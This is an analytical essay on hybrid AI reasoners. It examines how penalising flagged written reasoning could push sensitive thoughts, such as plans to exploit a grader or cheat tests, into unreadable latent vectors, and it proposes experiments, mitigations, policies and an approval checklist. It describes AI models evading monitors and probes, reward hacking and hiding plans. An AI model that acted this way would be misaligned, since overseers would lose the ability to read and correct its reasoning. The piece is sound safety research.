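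A second reason for doubt is that latent reasoning may be too weak for the steps that matter. If a long plan succeeds 80% of the time in text and 40% in latent mode, then with $\lambda = 0.5$ the monitor would have to flag more than 80% of the written plans before latent mode gave a higher expected reward. HyRea's accuracy collapsed as its latent spans grew longer, so a gap this large is realistic for some systems.

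Text isn't more accurate than latent mode in all of these models. HybridAgent was less accurate on MATH-500 when Zou and colleagues blocked latent mode, so a penalty on text would have no accuracy advantage to overcome, at least over whole answers in mathematics. HybridAgent's latent share was already rising during reinforcement learning, and a penalty on some of its text would tend to increase it too.

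A sensitive step can also be short. Deciding to exploit a grader may take a sentence, while the code to do it may take a page. If only the decision moved into latent mode, the code would remain in the text and might look like ordinary work. Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning.

HybridAgent's latent steps are fairly readable, so a developer could let the monitor read them too. If the monitor flags the latent version of a step with probability $d_L$ and the text version with probability $d_T$, latent mode pays better only when

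$$\lambda(d_T - d_L) > a_T - a_L$$

In the first example, $d_T$ is 0.60 and text's accuracy advantage is 0.04, so the incentive disappears once a readout lets the monitor catch 52% of the latent versions, nearly the rate it achieves on text.

But the reward now also puts pressure on the latent vectors, and models have already learned to evade probes under such pressure. Keeping the readout out of the reward would preserve it as an independent check but leave the incentive in place. The developer would need two readouts that fail in different ways to get both benefits, and nobody has shown that such a pair exists for a hybrid reasoner.

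The last counterargument is that the starting labels may hold. HybridAgent's training examples keep the steps that a reader needs in text, and the switch learns slowly wherever it is almost certain. The gradient gives a rough idea of how slowly. If each update moves the logit in proportion to the gradient, the number of updates needed to raise latent mode from a probability of $p_0$ to one half is proportional to

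$$\frac{1}{\lambda d - (a_T - a_L)}\left(e^{-\ell_0} - e^{\ell_0} - 2\ell_0\right), \qquad \ell_0 = \log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

A switch that starts at a probability of 0.3% needs about 14 times as many updates as one that starts at 5%. In practice, the delay could be longer, because the model has to sample the choice before it can be rewarded for it. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that at least one opens a span at that point is 34% if the probability is 5%, but only 2% if it is 0.3%.

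So good labels can delay displacement, possibly past the end of a short training run, but nothing in the formula stops it. In SWITCH's logged run, latent use eventually spread to every problem, which is a reason for caution.

### An experiment on a hybrid reasoner

No published experiment appears to have tested whether penalised reasoning moves from text into latent mode in a hybrid reasoner. Existing models would be large enough for a direct test.

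The main experiment has four conditions. A hybrid reasoner and a text-only model, trained from the same base on the same solutions, would each go through reinforcement learning once with and once without a penalty on flagged text. The base should be a model with no earlier reinforcement learning, such as the Qwen3-Base models behind HybridAgent. The monitor should check the text in all four conditions, but its flags should affect the reward only in the two with the penalty.

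Programming problems would again suit this experiment, with each problem in two matched versions. One version would have visible tests that a model can pass by cheating, and the other would have visible tests thorough enough to rule this out. Hidden tests would then check whether the code works. Code with honest mistakes can also pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, so the rate at which this happens on the thorough version would serve as a baseline to subtract from the rate on the other version.

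The main measure is how much the penalty raises the latent share of sensitive steps, beyond any rise in the latent share of other steps:

$$D = \big(s^{\text{on}}_{\text{sens}} - s^{\text{off}}_{\text{sens}}\big) - \big(s^{\text{on}}_{\text{other}} - s^{\text{off}}_{\text{other}}\big)$$

Suppose the penalty raises the latent share from 52% to 78% for sensitive steps and from 36% to 40% for the rest. Then $D$ is 26 − 4 = 22 points. With 100 sensitive and 1,900 other steps from each condition, all from different answers, the 95% margin is about plus or minus 13 points. Subtracting the change in other steps matters because a model like HybridAgent may drift towards latent mode with or without a penalty.

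The latent share has to be read together with the cheating rate, since the monitor would flag less text in every one of these cases:

| What the penalty did | Cheating, measured by hidden tests | Latent sensitive steps per answer | Flagged text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped the cheating | Falls | No rise | Falls |
| Changed the wording | About the same | No rise | Falls |
| Displaced the reasoning | About the same | Rises | Falls |

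The text-only model shows how much cheating remains under a penalty when there is no latent mode to move into. If the text-only model stops cheating and the hybrid doesn't, the hybrid probably avoided the penalty by reasoning in latent mode. If both keep cheating without mentioning it in their text, the ability to switch modes may have little to do with the problem. Experimenters could also block latent mode in the trained hybrid. If cheating then falls much more than honest performance does, the model was relying on latent mode to cheat.

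A penalty on some text makes all text riskier, so the switch might simply learn to use text less often. Training another hybrid as a fifth condition, with the same number of flags placed on text at random, would show how much of the movement into latent mode comes from this general effect.

The experimenter could tag the latent steps with the readouts and paired text runs from an ordinary audit, but should keep both out of the reward. Otherwise, training could change the measurements meant to detect displacement.

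The number of training runs matters more than the number of steps. Zhou and Tao got very different results from different random seeds, so with one run per condition, a difference could come from the seed alone. They also note that with three runs per condition, the p-value is 0.1 even if every run in one condition cheats and none in the other does. With four runs per condition, the same split would give a p-value of about 0.03.

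The experimenter could test the arithmetic as well as the overall prediction. Before training, they could stop the model at a sensitive step, make it continue many times in each mode, and measure $a_T$, $a_L$ and $d$. The formula then predicts which steps will move to latent mode at each penalty size. This takes a lot of computation, because measuring a 4-point accuracy gap to within 2 points requires about 3,300 continuations in each mode.

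A much cheaper pilot would leave out misconduct. The reward could penalise written multiplications in word problems and ignore subtractions. In the baker problem, displacement would remove 4 × 12 = 48 from the text and leave 48 − 30 = 18. The actual test problems would need harder multiplications that the text-only model can't do without writing them down, so that a right answer with no written multiplication would suggest the model multiplied in the latent steps. A program could flag written multiplications perfectly, and nobody would have to guess what counts as sensitive. If the multiplications moved, this would confirm that a penalty can make the model switch modes according to content, though not that a model can plan a deception in latent mode. If they stayed in text, the experimenter could raise the penalty and train for longer before concluding that it has little effect on when the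 model switches.

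## Keeping sensitive reasoning in readable text

Penalising the thoughts that a monitor flags can teach a model to move them into latent mode, and rewarding only correct answers doesn't ensure that they stay in text. A developer who wants to read these thoughts has to constrain either the training or the software that runs the finished model. Nobody appears to have tested such a constraint on a hybrid reasoner that had a chance to misbehave, so the evidence comes from mathematics problems and text-only models.

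### Keep the monitor's verdict out of the reward

The developer can run a monitor throughout training and record its flags, but leave them out of the reward. The model then earns nothing extra by moving a flagged thought out of text. For text models, the *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, similarly recommends that developers, all else equal, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice".

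In a hybrid reasoner, the rule has to cover more than the monitor, because SWITCH's two bonuses and VITAL's length term also favour latent mode. A developer who wants a switch that favours neither mode would have to remove all three.

A developer who doesn't supervise the model's reasoning gives up a way to correct bad reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think that supervision could make models reason more safely and help with tasks whose results are hard to evaluate. They accept that a dramatic improvement in alignment might justify a small loss of monitorability.

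This constraint can fail even if the developer follows it strictly, because training only the final output can also make the reasoning look safe. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes one way this happens. Later tokens depend on earlier ones, so safe-looking reasoning may make a safe output more likely, and training then reinforces both. In a hybrid reasoner, training could also reinforce an opening token that replaces an incriminating sentence. Two mitigations in the same paper improved monitorability and task performance compared with regular training, but nobody appears to have tried them on a hybrid reasoner.

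A developer could also screen each reward term before training. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* offers a framework for predicting which rewards make written reasoning harder to monitor. It would need an extension to cover rewards that change whether the model reasons in text or in hidden vectors.

### Label sensitive steps as text

HybridAgent's labelling pipeline could be adapted fairly easily to keep sensitive reasoning in readable text. A developer would add an instruction to do so, along with training examples that contain sensitive steps. The pipeline needs no human labellers, and the software checks that removing the boundary tokens restores the original solution exactly.

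Finding suitable examples is harder. Training on solutions in which a model notices a flaw in the grader and exploits it might teach the model to cheat. Solutions in which it reports the flaw are safer, but they only show the model writing about a flaw before reporting it, so it might still use latent mode to reason about exploiting one.

The best evidence for labelling is that HybridAgent's text remained useful to a monitor after reinforcement learning. Zou and colleagues don't report a version trained without the check on visible text, so nobody knows how much the labels contributed. The reward can also later shift the model's choice between text and hidden vectors away from the labels. A penalty for departing from the supervised model would slow this shift, and a developer could apply it only to the opening token so the rest of the model can still improve.

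### Pay the model to use text

A bonus for text on sensitive steps can offset a penalty that favours latent mode. In the earlier example, the monitor's flags cost text an average of 0.30, which left it with 0.50 against 0.76 for latent mode. With a bonus $b$, text earns more if

$$0.80 - 0.30 + b > 0.76, \qquad \text{so} \qquad b > 0.26$$

In general, the bonus has to exceed the expected penalty minus text's advantage in accuracy:

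$$b > \lambda d - (a_T - a_L)$$

If the program that pays the bonus recognises only 80% of sensitive steps, the average payment is $0.8b$, and $b$ has to exceed 0.325.

A bonus of 0.27 would cancel nine tenths of the penalty. An exploit planned openly in text would then earn 0.77, while honest work with nothing sensitive to write would still earn 0.54. An overseer could read the plan in the transcript and act on it, but training would still reward the exploit. Removing the penalty would bring the plan back into text just as well, without a bonus.

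A bonus makes more sense when latent mode's reward is only slightly higher than text's for some other reason. In the example with VITAL's length reward, the difference was 0.018, so a bonus of 0.02 for using text on sensitive steps would be enough. Larger bonuses reduce accuracy more. If the program mistook an ordinary step for a sensitive one and gave a bonus of 0.27, the model would learn to choose text even if this lowered its accuracy by 26 percentage points.

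The model could also earn the bonus without revealing anything, by writing a stock sentence about respecting the grader and planning the exploit in latent mode. This would earn 0.76 + 0.27 = 1.03. The developer could give the bonus only when the model uses no latent steps in that part of the answer, but this is close to banning them there. No published experiment appears to have tried such a bonus. SWITCH's bonus for latent mode is a discouraging precedent, because the model at first used latent mode less despite the bonus.

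### Block latent mode in chosen contexts

With boundary tokens, the software can set the opening token's probability to zero and rescale the rest:

$$p'(v) = \frac{p(v)}{1 - p(\text{open})} \quad \text{for every other token } v$$

In VITAL, the operator can set the gate's threshold to 0, so that every step counts as text. If the operator also bans latent mode in sensitive contexts during training, the model never samples the token that opens it there, so the reward can't train the model to use it in those contexts. This makes a ban more dependable than labels or a bonus.

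It is difficult to decide when to block latent mode. A classifier has to recognise a sensitive context before the reasoning happens, using only the question, any tool results and the text so far. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tasks are sensitive, and the classifier flags 9 of them along with 5% of the others. It would block latent mode on about 59 tasks and leave it available on one sensitive task. If blocking lowers accuracy by 9.4 points, as it did for the larger HybridAgent on MATH-500, average accuracy over all 1,000 tasks would fall by only about half a point.

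That loss might shrink further if the developer trained with the ban in place, because the model would practice reasoning without latent steps. Zou and colleagues blocked latent mode on every problem and only after training, so their test doesn't measure the loss from a selective ban.

A sensitive thought can also arise where nothing in the context suggests one. The baker problem looks harmless, but a model working on it might realise that the grader checks only the final number. Even HybridAgent's shortest span is probably long enough to contain that thought. The model could also do its sensitive thinking early, before the classifier has received any text that would trigger the ban.

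### Limit the total number of latent steps

A cap on latent steps limits how much serial computation the model can do without writing text. With $n$ latent steps in a row, it can do roughly $n + 1$ passes, compared with one for an ordinary model. SWITCH's usual four steps allow about 5 passes, and HybridAgent's spans allow between 17 and 257.

Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* develops a more careful measure of this kind, based on work at Google DeepMind. OpenAI has used a similar argument to defend Astra. Hashim reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Even HybridAgent's shortest span would increase its base model's depth by far more than a factor of two.

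A cap on latent steps has to count all the latent steps in a task. Capping each span separately doesn't work, because writing a word doesn't erase the latent steps before it. In HybridAgent, the layers store what they computed at every latent step, and later steps can read it directly, even after a tool call. Ten spans of 25 steps therefore allow almost as much unwritten serial computation as one span of 250.

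A cap should also apply from the start of training, because forcing a trained HybridAgent to leave each latent span after one step hurt its accuracy more than banning latent mode did. Even a strict cap would do little about a sensitive thought that needs only a few latent steps.

### Make the latent steps readable to the provider

The provider can train latent steps to decode into words and have its monitor read the words along with the text. HybridAgent's nearest-word readout already allows this with little extra computation.

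Zou and colleagues say reasoning in vectors has an advantage over hidden text. Many providers keep chains of thought from customers to protect their intellectual property. Some return them encrypted, but Panfilov and colleagues, whom Zou and colleagues cite, replayed such traces into a related model and got it to transcribe them. If the reasoning exists only as vectors on the provider's computers, there is no text to leak. But a provider that inspects the full readout creates such text and has to protect its logs.

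The readout may be unreliable on the steps that matter most, and training could make it less reliable. Zou and colleagues suggest that a critic could read latent spans during training and assign credit to each span. This would make the readout part of the reward, which could train the model to reason in ways the readout misses. They also suggest using the critic to stop an attempt before the model calls a tool. This is safer, provided training doesn't count the stopped attempts as failures.

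### Use a text-only model for high-stakes work

A developer can avoid the need to recognise sensitive thoughts by choosing a model based on what the agent is allowed to do. Any agent that can spend money, change important files or work on the developer's own training code would reason only in text. A separate text model is better for this than a hybrid with latent mode switched off, because the larger HybridAgent did much worse than a matched text agent when its latent mode was blocked.

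High-stakes work often involves long tasks with tools, where hybrid reasoning seems to help most. On WebWalker, the 14-billion-parameter HybridAgent scored 49.5%, while the best text agent of the same size scored 40.5%. The extra computing cost of reasoning in text is easier to accept than the lower score. Zou and colleagues estimate that generating answers to a million questions costs $470 with the text agent and $176 with HybridAgent, both at 14 billion parameters. The difference is about three hundredths of a cent per question, though it would be much larger for a frontier model.

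The separation could fail when agents work together, because a text-only agent might hand part of its task to a hybrid agent or receive a message that contains latent vectors. Zou and colleagues suggest that one agent's whole record, including its latent steps, could serve as its message to another. A text-only rule would have to cover every agent working on the task.

### A rule about mode can't make the text complete

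Even if these constraints worked perfectly, a hybrid reasoner would be only as readable as an ordinary text model. The constraints determine whether the model's next input is a written token or a vector, but a model in text mode can still do reasoning that doesn't appear in the text.

The Decoder describes one of Anthropic's blackmail tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote nothing about being tested, but descriptions of its internal vectors included the phrase "safety evaluation context". The model wasn't using a latent mode, so forcing it to use text wouldn't have changed the transcript.

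Keeping a model in text mode helps most on tasks it can't do without writing out its reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, harmless-looking text isn't strong evidence of safety, so developers also need to measure how much the model can do without writing its reasoning out.

### The case for latent reasoning

Developers of hybrid reasoners have reasons to resist these limits. Zhou and colleagues say that long written reasoning takes a lot of computation to generate, and they consider most of it less essential than a few important tokens. Zou and colleagues argue that vectors allow faster and more expressive thinking, and that text can be kept for the tool calls, key decisions and final answer that users need. They consider the remaining text and the provider's readout sufficient for oversight.

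Developers also face commercial pressure to build models that reveal less of their reasoning. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion column from September 2026, argues that such models could be cheaper and more powerful, and that Astra has started a race to build them.

*Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Delaney, Guest and Araujo, September 2025) uses the term "monitorability tax" for what developers lose by resisting that pressure and keeping their models monitorable. It compares this loss with what society gains. If the tax is small, voluntary agreements between companies might be enough. A larger tax might require national rules, or an international agreement if governments fear that development would move abroad.

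Nobody knows how much efficiency models will give up by keeping their reasoning in readable text. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* describes an informal survey of AI safety researchers, whose median estimate was that reasoning in vectors would be 10 times as efficient by the time AI matches human abilities in every area. One author guesses that coordination to keep reasoning readable would fail if the gain were more than about 3 times. HybridAgent's measured speed-up of 1.8 to 2.6 times is below that, but it comes from small models.

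The author is also unsure whether to delay latent reasoning at all. A delay would give researchers a few more years of insight into how AI systems think. But if an agreement then collapsed, companies might apply large amounts of computing power to the newly permitted designs, causing a sudden and dangerous jump in capabilities.

### Policy proposals and commitments

Korbak and colleagues recommend that developers create tests of monitorability, publish the results in the system cards that accompany new models, and use them in decisions about training and release. If monitorability declines during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. Doing so might not have reduced SWITCH's accuracy, since its logged run was more accurate after 200 training steps than after 800. Korbak and colleagues don't say whether users should see the reasoning, because publishing it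 could create pressure to make it look safe.

Delaney and colleagues also want published tests. They ask governments to build ways of verifying compliance before any rules exist, and they ask outside researchers to develop methods for monitoring new architectures in case the effort to preserve written reasoning fails. Governments could also limit their own purchases to models whose reasoning is sufficiently monitorable.

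Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) sets out what companies should disclose. It covers internal models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, because an architecture is easier to stop early in development. Companies would report how much serial reasoning each model can do without writing it down, let outside experts check their evidence roughly every six months, and publish a policy on trading monitorability for performance. The tests would include fine-tuning a model to do a forbidden side task without a monitor noticing. For a hybrid model, this test would show how easily the model can learn to hide a plan in latent steps.

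Current disclosure falls short of this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends reporting four indicators: how natural the written reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect problems, and how much the reasoning helps monitors do so. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none reports all four.

No developer appears to have promised to keep sensitive reasoning in readable text. OpenAI has reportedly limited how often Astra reuses layers so that its researchers can still monitor the model, although the company has said that its ability to do so "decreased" from the previous model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to exceed certain capability limits until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI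 chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He didn't specify the first limit or when it would apply.

OpenAI also signed agreements for outside testing with four assessors on 16 November, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). One of them, Apollo Research, will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months to examine whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Apollo will publish its conclusions, although OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

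*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* discusses two forms that a firmer commitment could take. Companies could promise not to train models that reason in vectors, or promise only that their models will be sufficiently monitorable. The first promise would be easier to check but would rule out every hybrid reasoner. The second could allow a hybrid that keeps its sensitive steps in text, if companies could agree on a test of monitorability and a passing score.

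Governments have mostly asked for information. Under the European Union's code of practice, reports on monitorability are filed with the EU's AI Office, according to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*. These reports can help regulators notice a decline in monitorability but don't prevent one. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

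WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) lists federal proposals on outside audits, emergency shutdown and the monitoring of AI agents, but mentions no requirement for readable reasoning. The White House Accord, which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, relies mainly on self-regulation. Trump called it "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

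### Checks before approving a hybrid reasoner

So for now, the decision is largely up to whoever approves the model. The checks that take the fewest resources, and those most likely to rule a model out, should come first.

1. Compare the hybrid with a text model that had the same training, at the same total number of steps. If the hybrid is no better at the intended work, use the text model.
2. Read every term of the reward. Ask for retraining if it included a monitor's verdict on the text or the latent steps, or if it paid the model to write less.
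3. Run the software that users will get. Confirm that it records every switch and enough information to recover the latent vectors, and that a ban on latent mode actually works.
4. Measure the latent share of sensitive steps and of equally difficult ordinary steps at several points in training. If the gap is growing, consider an earlier version of the model.
5. Give both models tasks on which they can cheat. Compare how often a monitor catches each one, first from its actions alone and then with its text.
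6. Fine-tune a copy of the hybrid to do a forbidden task without being caught, and see whether the text or the readout still gives it away.
7. Approve the model only for specific uses, with a limit on total latent steps and a text-only rule for high-stakes work. Repeat checks 2 to 6 after any further training.
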